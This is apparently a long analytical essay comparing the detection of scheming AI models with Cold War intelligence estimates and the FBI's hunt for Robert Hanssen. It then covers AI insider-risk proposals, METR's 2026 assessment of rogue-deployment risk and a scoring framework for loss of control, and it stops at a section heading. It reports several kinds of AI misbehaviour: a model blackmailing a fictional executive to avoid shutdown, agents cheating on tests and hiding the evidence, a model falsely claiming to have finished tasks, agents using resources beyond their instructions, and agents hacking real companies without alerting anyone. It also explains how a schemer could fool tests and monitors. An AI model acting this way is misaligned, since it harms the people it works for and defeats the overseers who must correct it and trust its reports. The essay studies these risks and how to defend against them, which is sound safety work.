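Yarhi-Milo's three indicators work differently for an AI. Military capability can suggest a state's intentions because the state chose to pay for it. An AI model didn't choose its abilities. If a model is good at finding software flaws, that is because its developer trained it to be, or because the skill came with general competence. The analyst still needs to know what the model can do, but learns almost nothing about its goals from this.

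AI models also have no close counterpart to Soviet military doctrine. A developer may publish principles for its model, but these describe the developer's intentions rather than the model's. The model's statements about its values don't commit it to anything, and a schemer would make the same ones. Soviet military writings were more useful as evidence of intentions because officers had to train by them.

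Behavior is the most useful of the three, provided the analyst finds actions that would put a schemer at a disadvantage. For example, a model might report a flaw in its own monitoring that nobody else had noticed. This is good evidence that the model isn't scheming if a schemer would have kept quiet, but weaker evidence if a schemer would reveal a minor flaw to gain trust.

Researchers studying an AI model can also gather evidence in ways that Kremlin analysts could not. They can put the model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time. They can search its training data for what the developer rewarded, which helped three of Anthropic's audit teams find a hidden goal. What they learn from one copy of the model usually applies to the other copies, whereas evidence about one Soviet official might not apply to another.

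In other respects, the analyst has less to work with than Team B did. Team B could draw on decades of Soviet conduct, while a model may be only a few months old, and further training could change its goals. Soviet leaders could not read the secret American estimates of them, but a model may have learned from published accounts of the tests it will face. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen with material from a Russian source, but a model may have no accomplice who knows its secret and could be recruited to reveal it.

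An AI company could still repeat the Team B exercise with some changes. One team would argue that the model is scheming and another that it isn't, using the same transcripts and the same access to the model. Both would write down the result they expect before each experiment. For example, the first team might predict that the model will misbehave when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. If the model then behaves well, that team would have to lower its estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, and it could not later cite the good behavior as proof of how well the model hides its scheming.

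## The search for the FBI spy Robert Hanssen

Team B had to judge a foreign government from the outside, while FBI investigators in the 1990s were looking for a spy inside US intelligence. The spy had passed the usual background checks and could read some of the files on the search. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. The actual spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence, the work of catching Soviet spies.

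### How Hanssen avoided detection

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. He stopped in 1981, spied again from 1985 to 1991, and started a third time in 1999. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the public summary of its inquiry, calls him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history. He betrayed dozens of people secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom the Soviets executed, and handed over documents on US nuclear war strategy. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) puts his earnings at about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

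Hanssen knew what the FBI did and didn't check. He regularly searched its case database for his own name, his address and the places where he left documents for the Russians. The database could record each user's searches, but nobody looked at those records unless someone had already made an accusation. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's investigation into a spy working for Russia. Hanssen was the spy, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, and within a day he had found that officer's name.

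His knowledge also affected when he spied. He told the inspector general's investigators that he had stopped in 1991 out of guilt. They doubted this because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and he knew the FBI and CIA were starting a new joint hunt for spies.

Hanssen twice explained away behavior that could have exposed him. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files on Soviet operations. He then grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, claiming he had done it to demonstrate a security flaw, and nobody questioned him. Later, technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, and he said he had needed it to connect a color printer. An AI model could likewise report a flaw in its monitoring to hide that it had already exploited the flaw.

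The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen escaped detection because of the FBI's poor security, not because he was especially cunning. He put much of the Russian money into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and in 1986 he used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked him for a detailed financial disclosure, and it reinvestigated his background only once. His case is therefore better evidence of the danger of leaving checks unused than of an insider's ability to beat good ones.

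Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow in the same years as Hanssen, is better evidence that an insider can beat a security check. Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, a military college, notes that Ames passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means.

### The wrong suspect

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and FBI lost nearly every important source they had against the Soviet Union. An FBI task force reported in 1987 that it had found no evidence of a spy in the bureau. But the FBI's records were so poor that the task force couldn't tell who had access to the lost cases, so it investigated nobody. In 1993 a joint team listed 40 CIA employees who had access to the lost operations, but made no such list for the FBI. Ames was on the CIA list, and the FBI arrested him in 1994. The FBI then kept looking for another spy and assumed early on that this one also worked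 at the CIA.

The investigators settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had uncovered evidence against Felix Bloch, a US diplomat suspected of spying. Someone had warned the Russians about the Bloch investigation, and few people at the CIA knew about it. The inspector general considered Kelley a reasonable first suspect.

CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* describes how the investigators then tested Kelley. He passed an FBI polygraph. Next, an agent posing as a Russian intelligence officer came to his door and offered to get him out of the country, and Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. According to his lawyer, the investigators treated both results as signs of guilt, reasoning that only a brilliant spy could beat the polygraph and see through the trick.

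Bayes' rule shows how weak this reasoning was. Suppose that 84 percent of innocent people and 20 percent of spies pass a polygraph. An investigator who gives Kelley a 50 percent chance of being guilty should lower it to about 19 percent when he passes. If the investigator assumes that a spy this good would always pass, the chance rises only from 50 to 54 percent, and only because some innocent people fail. Reporting the visitor could hardly count against Kelley, because almost any innocent officer would have done the same.

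The investigators also applied accurate clues to the wrong man. They asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether Kelley talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs, both of which fitted Hanssen. They found a park map on which Kelley had marked his jogging routes, and thought the marks showed where he left documents. About a third of the 25 or so investigators believed he was telling the truth. Some senior FBI managers had serious doubts too, but the bureau still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented his guilt as certain. The CIA suspended Kelley for a year and a half.

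David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS that the leads had pointed to the CIA. CBS adds that, according to the FBI, Hanssen had helped direct the investigators there. The inspector general blamed the FBI's reluctance to suspect its own people. Both explanations could be true, but the FBI had reasons to look at itself. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying, told the bureau in 1997 that he had heard about Hanssen breaking into a computer. According to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, the FBI didn't follow this up because it already knew about the break-in.

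The investigators finally offered Russian intelligence veterans money for information. One of them sold the FBI the KGB's file on the spy for $7 million, according to LAist's *Robert Hanssen a Brief History*. The file didn't name Hanssen, because he had never told the Russians who he was, but it came with a tape of his voice and a bag he had handled.

The team played the tape, and the voice clearly wasn't Kelley's. Some members said he must have had someone else make the call. Then an FBI employee recognized the speaker as Hanssen. Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that laboratory staff also found two fingerprints on a piece of the black plastic garbage bag and matched them to his personnel file. The FBI offered him a job at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and arrested him on February 18, 2001, after he left a package for the Russians.

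### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers had asked for random polygraph tests of staff. Their superiors refused, mostly because they feared that innocent people would fail. The inspector general later counted the lack of testing among the FBI's failures, but the superiors' fear was reasonable.

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies, most of them using mock crimes, and concluded that the test can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. This finding applies to questions about a specific event, asked of people who haven't learned to beat the test. Security screeners have to ask general questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed a secret, and screening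 results are almost certainly less accurate.

The council imagined giving 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test more accurate than a polygraph is likely to be. The examiner can set the test to flag people even when the signs are weak, or only when they are strong.

| Setting | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies who pass | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
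| Flags readily | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Flags rarely | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

Nearly everyone the test flags is innocent because the base rate, the share of spies among those tested, is so low. If b is the base rate, s the share of spies the test flags and f the share of innocent people it flags, then:

P(spy | flagged) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With s = 0.8, f = 0.16 and b = 0.001, 0.5 percent of the people the test flags are guilty. If half of those tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, the figure would be about 83 percent. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy does. The council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, which is an even lower base rate than in the example.

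The council concluded that polygraph tests aren't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, though it accepted that the tests might deter people who believe they work. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, but he thought financial disclosure would have deterred him most.

Szady used a similar argument to defend the FBI's failure to notice Hanssen. Plenty of employees spend a lot on their homes, he suggested, and breaking into a computer doesn't make someone a spy. Each clue is weak evidence by itself, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose each warning sign appears for 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest employees. One such sign raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1 percent to 1.6 percent. Three such signs, if unrelated, raise it to about 80 percent.

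By the late 1990s the FBI had at least three warning signs about Hanssen: the break-in, the password software, and a 1990 report from his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, who had told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash. These signs were probably not fully independent, since an interest in computers could explain both the break-in and the software. The FBI had no central place for collecting such reports, so nobody could weigh them together.

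### AI models as insiders

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) propose applying to AI what security staff know about people like Hanssen. Paul Martin used to head the British government's authority on protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well for an "entity". They describe human and AI insiders with the same six variables, which the table applies to Hanssen and to an AI model.

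| Variable | Hanssen | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality: whether the harm is deliberate | Knew that he was betraying secrets | May deceive because of its design or instructions, or in ways nobody foresaw |
| External influence: whether someone else directs it | Volunteered, then worked with Russian handlers | An outsider could plant instructions or corrupt its training data |
| Covertness: how well the insider hides | Hid his name even from the Russians | Has probably read about every publicly known insider |
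| Timing: when the insider turns | Three years after joining | Before the organization starts using it, or later, after new data or instructions |
| Access: what the insider can reach | Read many files he had no need to see | Often has wide access, because it can process so much |
| Competence: what the insider is able to do | Good with computers, careless with money | Reads and analyzes much faster than a person |

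Martin and Mercer also match security measures for people with measures for AI. An employer checks a person's criminal record, qualifications and possibly mental health before trusting them, and a company can similarly test a model, examine its training data and read its model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's purpose and abilities. After granting access, the company can use much the same measures for both, including access limits, automated monitoring and investigation of leads. Martin and Mercer list a dozen organizational foundations, such as leadership and security culture, in identical words for people and AI, which suggests that these foundations are too general to help a company much in deciding what to do differently for AI.

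Two of the matches are weaker than the list suggests. Deterrence of human insiders is aimed at the insiders themselves, but for AI, Martin and Mercer want to deter outsiders who might manipulate the model. They also match disciplinary sanctions with decommissioning the model. Decommissioning could deter only a model that cares about being shut down, and they doubted that current models did. They thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner was about to decommission it.

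### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which a model acted against its owner in that situation. According to Graves, researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle canceled the shutdown. The researchers then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios some models leaked confidential information. Anthropic called this behavior "agentic misalignment".

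The experiment shows that models could misuse an insider's access in this way, but not how often they would do so in a real office, because the researchers had put the threat, the secret and the means of using it into a single inbox. Anthropic later suggested that Claude had learned the behavior from its training data, which includes decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. If so, Martin and Mercer may have been right that the model felt no grievance, but that would not have changed the email Kyle received.

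Claude's blackmail also differs from Hanssen's spying because Claude openly threatened its target. This was misaligned behavior but not scheming. A schemer in Claude's position might have said nothing and secretly copied itself elsewhere.

Later models did better on the blackmail test. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero. It also found that training a model on the reasons for good behavior worked much better than training it on examples of that behavior, which made little difference. But Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on other alignment tests depended partly on recognizing that they were tests. The same recognition could explain its improvement on the blackmail test, especially as the Kyle scenario is now famous.

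### Clearance and counterintelligence for AI

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues ask the US government to include AI models in its insider risk programs. They report that the military already runs models on classified networks and that its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. But most of the government's rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so the programs may not cover AI models.

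They recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and monitors. They also want the government to state in advance what behavior would disqualify a model from access, as it does for people with security clearances. The FBI had no such practice for Hanssen's security violations, and his colleagues tried to limit his access informally.

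More narrowly, Graves proposes that intelligence agencies employ AI counterintelligence officers with security clearances and enough technical knowledge to understand an audit of a model. These officers would work for the agency, not the company that sold it the model. They would check which data each AI agent had used, which reports it had helped to write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. They would recheck each model periodically, since a developer may change its training and researchers may discover new faults.

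Her main worry is an AI that influences what analysts believe. She compares it to Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 and so could affect how his own service understood its enemy. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI "co-workers" into its analysts' software, partly to help draft key judgments. If such a system proved unreliable, its developer could fix the model, but only the agency could work out which past reports it had distorted and which decisions had relied on them.

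Graves expects most of the oddities these officers find to be innocent, and the polygraph arithmetic shows how many there could be. Suppose an agency's AI agents carry out a million tasks a month and deliberately distort ten of them. If the officers' tools flag 80 percent of the distorted tasks and 1 percent of the others, they will flag 8 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. The officers would then need a second, more careful check that could rule out most of the false alarms with little effort. The National Research Council pointed out that polygraph examiners lack such a follow-up test, which doctors often have.

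### What changes when the insider has copies

Hanssen's colleagues were mostly loyal, and the FBI could infer very little about them from his decision to spy. Copies of one AI model share their training and probably their dispositions. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an employee is a spy and the same chance that a model is a schemer. A company with 10,000 employees should expect about ten spies, and the chance that it has none is only about 1 in 22,000. A company that runs 10,000 copies of the model also has ten schemers on average, but if the copies do share their dispositions, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none of them are schemers and a 0.1 percent chance that all 10,000 are.

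This makes screening easier in one respect, because the company can test the same model many times. Suppose a test catches a schemer in only 10 percent of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of catching it at least once in 50 runs is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Repetition also helps with false alarms. If a test as accurate as the polygraph flagged an honest model in 16 percent of runs and a schemer in 80 percent, 50 runs would produce about 8 flags for the honest model and 40 for the schemer. The company could easily tell the two models apart, even though schemers were rare. The FBI couldn't do this with a polygraph, because a nervous employee who fails once will probably fail again.

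But repeated tests of a model may not be independent either. If a schemer recognizes the test, it will probably recognize it every time and behave well in all 50 runs. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it always recognizes the test, and that otherwise each run has a 20 percent chance of catching it. A single run then has a 10 percent chance of catching it overall. Fifty runs have only about a 50 percent chance, and 5,000 runs would do no better. Honest models can also fail a particular test repeatedly because of some harmless habit.

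Copies can also behave differently because they receive different instructions and read different material. An outsider could hide instructions in a document and take over only the copy that reads it. Martin and Mercer also warn that well-meaning developers can gradually change a model's instructions until its behavior deteriorates. In such cases the company does have a single bad insider among many good ones, and tests of the original model may not reveal it.

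The consequences of catching an insider also differ. The FBI could arrest Hanssen and keep its other agents, but a company that finds a model scheming has to suspect every copy, including any it uses to check the others' work. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which should make shared faults less likely. Some may remain, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

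### Does intent matter?

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. They use the US government's definition, which says an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An insider needs only authorized access and the ability to take damaging actions, and AI models have both. They add that misbehavior in a staged test doesn't mean a model will misbehave in actual use.

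Martin and Mercer are more doubtful about intent. They look for benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency when judging whether to trust a person. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI, but that benign intentions are less clear-cut because a model's output depends on its training and instructions. They argue that a language model's misleading answers aren't evidence of scheming, because it lacks consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (January 2025), they accepted research findings that some models were already capable of scheming.

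Their argument from consciousness doesn't settle the matter, since a model could be disposed to pursue a goal and hide it without being conscious. Their caution is still useful, because people readily see human motives in a machine's behavior. The FBI misread even a human's behavior when it took Kelley for a master spy.

Pistillo and colleagues are largely right about estimating damage. A leaked list of agents is equally dangerous whether the leaker was a traitor, a careless clerk or a confused model. But they also conclude that AI models "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel", which is wrong in ways that matter for defense. An AI model has no bank account for investigators to check and no worried brother-in-law to report it. A company can test a model thousands of times, but all its copies may turn against the company at once.

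Intent also matters when a company chooses a remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough for a confused model, but a scheming model would understand them and might follow them only when someone was checking. Graves therefore treats a model's wrong answers as an accuracy problem and reserves counterintelligence for systems that have access, discretion and influence over what an agency believes. This would save her officers a lot of work, but they would still have to decide whether a distorted report was accidental or deliberate.

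Investigators of human spies can learn from past cases. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs counted 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, and noted that money seemed to be the main motive. But nobody knows the base rate or the usual warning signs for scheming AI.

Some of the FBI's remedies would still work against an AI agent. A company can block the agent from searching the files about its own monitoring, and review the log when it tries. Hanssen would have struggled to explain why he kept looking up his own address. An AI agent might have a better excuse, because the company may have asked it to work on the monitoring software. The log would therefore need to record the agent's task. The agent also must not be able to change the log. Hanssen couldn't search for, explain away or destroy the evidence the FBI used to identify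 him, which was a tape and a garbage bag in Moscow.

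## METR's 2026 assessment of AI agents inside four companies

In early 2026, METR assessed the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It knew which systems to examine but had to judge whether they might do something that nobody had yet caught them doing, whereas the FBI knew that someone had betrayed its sources and had to find out who. METR organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might.

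### What the companies shared

In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said it wanted to regularly assess whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. In May 2026, it published the first such assessment, a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

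Outside evaluators have usually tested a single model around the time of its release. METR instead assessed whole companies so it could include unreleased models and repeat the assessment periodically. This also let it study opportunity, which depends on a company's security as well as the model.

METR looked for the conditions for a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For example, an agent running an experiment might start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them working after the experiment ended. A rogue deployment is robust if it can survive the company's security and monitoring.

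METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. "Plausibly" here means that the agents could have started such a deployment, not that they probably would have. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

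### Means and opportunity

To assess the agents' means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from other organizations, and eight open-ended challenges. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, gives an example of poor judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in four runs.

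A robust rogue deployment would depend on these weaker skills, because the agents would have to anticipate what investigators would look for and avoid serious mistakes over a long series of actions. The companies were therefore relying partly on their agents being bad at adversary modeling.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. The most advanced models also had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which made them easier to monitor. The silent reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that this protection may be weakening.

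### Looking for a motive

METR had to consider the agents' motives to forecast what they might do, and it couldn't assume that they wanted money, revenge or freedom. A detective, by contrast, usually considers motive after a crime. If a rich man dies and his nephew inherits, the detective can assume that the nephew likes money, because most people do. If other evidence proves that the nephew killed him, a prosecutor doesn't usually have to prove why.

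METR therefore looked at how agents had behaved on difficult tasks. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter that argues for mandatory outside assessments, reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both. METR drew these incidents from companies' public documents, private reports it received, and its own tests, on which agents had cheated.

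METR rated each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. An agent that borrows a password to finish a job and says so would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness.

Some agents were clearly deceptive. One accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its own answer so it wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Another tried to trick the program checking its solution to a cryptographic puzzle, using an exploit that erased itself afterwards. In Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity, the erasure was labeled a cleanup to avoid detection.

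METR also found cheating in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on its hardest tasks. On one programming task that METR had made especially difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. Companies report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours attributes to easier tasks.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task 29 percent of the time, up from 7 percent for the previous model. An impossible task makes dishonesty easy to measure, because every claim of success is false.

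METR also considered the incentives that training creates. Rewarding an agent for appearing to finish a task can reinforce cheating that goes undetected, as in the earlier example of the program-repair model. Evaluators therefore have reason to expect the cheating to continue, much as the detective's knowledge of people gives reason to suspect the nephew.

The same incentive could explain why an agent would start a rogue deployment. Agents usually have limited computing power, and 80,000 Hours argues that taking more would help them finish tasks and earn approval. In one test, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the results, so it found a free model online and used that instead. Secretly running extra copies of itself would be a much bigger step, but could serve the same purpose.

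This motive explains a small deployment better than a robust one. An agent that wants computing power for a task has little reason to keep its copies running once the task is over, and even less reason to protect them from investigators. An agent with a long-term goal could have reason to do both. But METR was not aware of any agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

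METR could rule out highly robust deployments because the agents lacked the means, without deciding whether the agents would have wanted them. For more capable agents, the answer will depend much more on motive. Secure AI Now describes the difference between cheating to finish a task and subverting oversight to preserve autonomy as "a gap in capability". Capability is at most half of the difference, because the agent would also need a reason to preserve its autonomy.

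The incidents are still relevant to scheming. The agent with the self-erasing exploit pursued a high score in a way its developers didn't want and strategically hid the evidence, so it meets the definition of scheming used here. But as far as anyone knows, its goal didn't extend beyond the task.

A goal limited to one task can still lead to serious harm, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the OpenAI agents often recognized that hacking real companies was unrelated to their assignment, but most continued, and none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI.

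METR's investigation found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it, as Platformer reported. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had earlier described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. Both explanations involve cheating on a test, but they call for different remedies, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive to fool the scorer.

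### Why staged demonstrations counted for little

METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment, in which researchers stage a situation that might lead a model to misbehave, as in Anthropic's well-known experiment with the fictional executive Kyle. It also gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model tends to behave.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the assessment with Hjalmar Wijk, has since written in a personal capacity that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

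A staged demonstration can mislead in the other direction. Researchers choose the temptation and often remove the harmless alternatives, so the result may reveal more about the scenario than about how the model behaves at work. More realism would help, but Uuk and colleagues argue that highly realistic evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous behaviors, because responsible researchers can't give a model a real chance to cause a disaster.

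METR's own tasks are also artificial, but an agent that cheats on one has really cheated. Claude's threat against Kyle, by contrast, could harm nobody, and a model might treat the whole situation as fiction. METR also considered experiments with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. These can show what training can produce, even if they don't show how an ordinary model would act.

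A different weakness of the incidents is that nobody knows how many tasks they came from. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports honestly will report more incidents than one that doesn't monitor them. The 44 cases therefore show that agents do such things, but not how often, and they don't support a fair ranking of the companies.

METR also took into account that it knew of no power grabs by the agents. As with the missing Soviet submarine detector, how much this tells us depends on how likely somebody would have been to notice. The agents were poor at stealth, so the absence of known power grabs is more reassuring, provided they weren't sandbagging. The same absence will be weaker evidence about models that are better at hiding.

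### The limits of a voluntary assessment

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its unpublished information. If companies with worse results were more likely to withdraw, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was. There is no sign that any company withdrew, but readers can't check. Participation was voluntary, unlike in the NRC's exercises, which the agency could require nuclear plants to join.

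Companies could also redact or anonymize unpublished information about themselves. METR noted this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but if evaluators do so only when the claims are unflattering, the report will favor the companies.

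METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. By December 5, it had not published one, though it had published narrower studies, including an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The finding that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust is therefore still based on the models of February and March, which developers have since surpassed.

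*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. On that schedule, METR would have published at least two more reports since May.

### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

METR combined its evidence through judgment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November, turned a similar scheme into a number. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and multiplied the three:

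loss-of-control score = M × C × E

They divided these factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks. The five motives are curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favoring AI interests over human ones, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Capability covers autonomy, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Evasion covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

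Unlike METR's "opportunity", evasion describes only the model. A model would have the same evasion score at a company with excellent monitoring as at one with none, but it would have much more opportunity at the unmonitored company.

Multiplying the scores makes sense if they are accurate, because a model with no harmful motive or no ability to do harm shouldn't receive a high overall score, whatever its other scores. But the method gives badly wrong results if a model can hide its motive. In this invented example, each score runs from 0 to 1.

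| Model | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Schemer, true values | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Schemer, as tested | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.014 |

Scored on its true values, the schemer is more than five times as dangerous as the careless model. But it behaves well in the motive tests, so its measured score is about an eighth of the careless model's.

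The error can grow as the schemer gets better at hiding. Suppose the skills that let a model evade monitors also help it fool motive tests, so that the tests detect only a fraction 1 − E of its true motive. The measured score is then:

M(1 − E) × C × E

If M and C are both 1, the score is 0.25 when E is 0.5, 0.09 when E is 0.9, and about 0.01 when E is 0.99. As E rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the true danger nearly doubles, but the measured score falls by about 96 percent.

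A different formula wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest model with the same abilities could also score 0.02, 0.9 and 0.8, and no formula can distinguish two models with identical scores. Averaging the three scores, for example, would give both models 0.57, which might alert the company to the schemer but would raise the same alarm about the honest model.

A company that doesn't trust the motive score could set motive to 1, much as the NRC assumes its attackers are hostile. Both models would then score 0.72, and the company would have to guard against both. This is safer, but it requires adding safeguards that an honest model doesn't need.

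### What a correlation of 0.84 can show

Huang and colleagues checked their scores against simulations of longer tasks. The simulations covered four areas of misbehavior in which the models could engage: changing their own development without authorization, undermining rival agents, pursuing hidden objectives, and working with other agents to get around restrictions. Each area had five scenarios with 20 versions each, for a total of 400 test cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and an automated monitor didn't detect it.

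Models with higher overall scores tended to fail more often. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. For individual combinations of model and scenario, it was 0.57.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. They also found that Qwen models showed stronger misaligned motives when they used extended reasoning.

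Thirteen models is a small sample. If they were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of them were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Even a correlation of 0.54 would be useful, because a company could run the cheaper component tests first and use the results to decide which models and scenarios to test in expensive simulations.

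The correlation doesn't show that either set of tests predicts what models will do in real use. In some of the simulations, the instructions supplied the harmful goal. In one, the instructions were to hide a copy of some malicious software before deleting the original, and to leave this out of the report. A model that complies is following bad instructions, which is closer to misuse than to scheming. A general tendency to follow such instructions could raise a model's results on both sets of tests, even if the model had no goals of its own.

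Scheming might even strengthen the measured correlation. A schemer that recognized both sets of tests would get a low score and a low failure rate, just as a safe model would. Similarly, Robert Hanssen might have done well on a loyalty questionnaire and then reported a staged approach by someone posing as a Russian agent. If he had, including him in a study of the questionnaire would have made the questionnaire look more accurate.

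A correlation also does not give the probability of failure. If every model failed a thousand times less often in real use than in the simulations, the correlation would still be 0.84. The scores could therefore rank models correctly, but a company could not tell from them whether the worst model was dangerous.

Huang and colleagues also used the scores to choose remedies, and found that fine-tuning and monitoring aimed at a model's particular weaknesses reduced its failures. This is useful if the training removes the motive, but training could also teach a model to hide its motive in situations that resemble the tests, and the score would fall in either case.

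Researchers could check the motive score by running the 29 tasks on models built with known hidden goals, such as those in *AuditBench*. If these models scored as low on motive as unaltered ones, a low score would be poor evidence that any other model was safe. If they scored higher, that would be more encouraging, though a schemer that had learned to hide its goal on its own might still hide it better in the tests than these models do.

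## Anthropic's reports on the risk from its own models

METR and Huang and colleagues assessed other organizations' models. Anthropic also assesses its own, in a series of reports that began in 2025. Each report is a threat model in which the possible adversary is a Claude model, the company's main product. Anthropic describes how the model might contribute to a catastrophe without anyone telling it to, argues that this is unlikely, and rates the risk in words.

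### From "very low" to "low"

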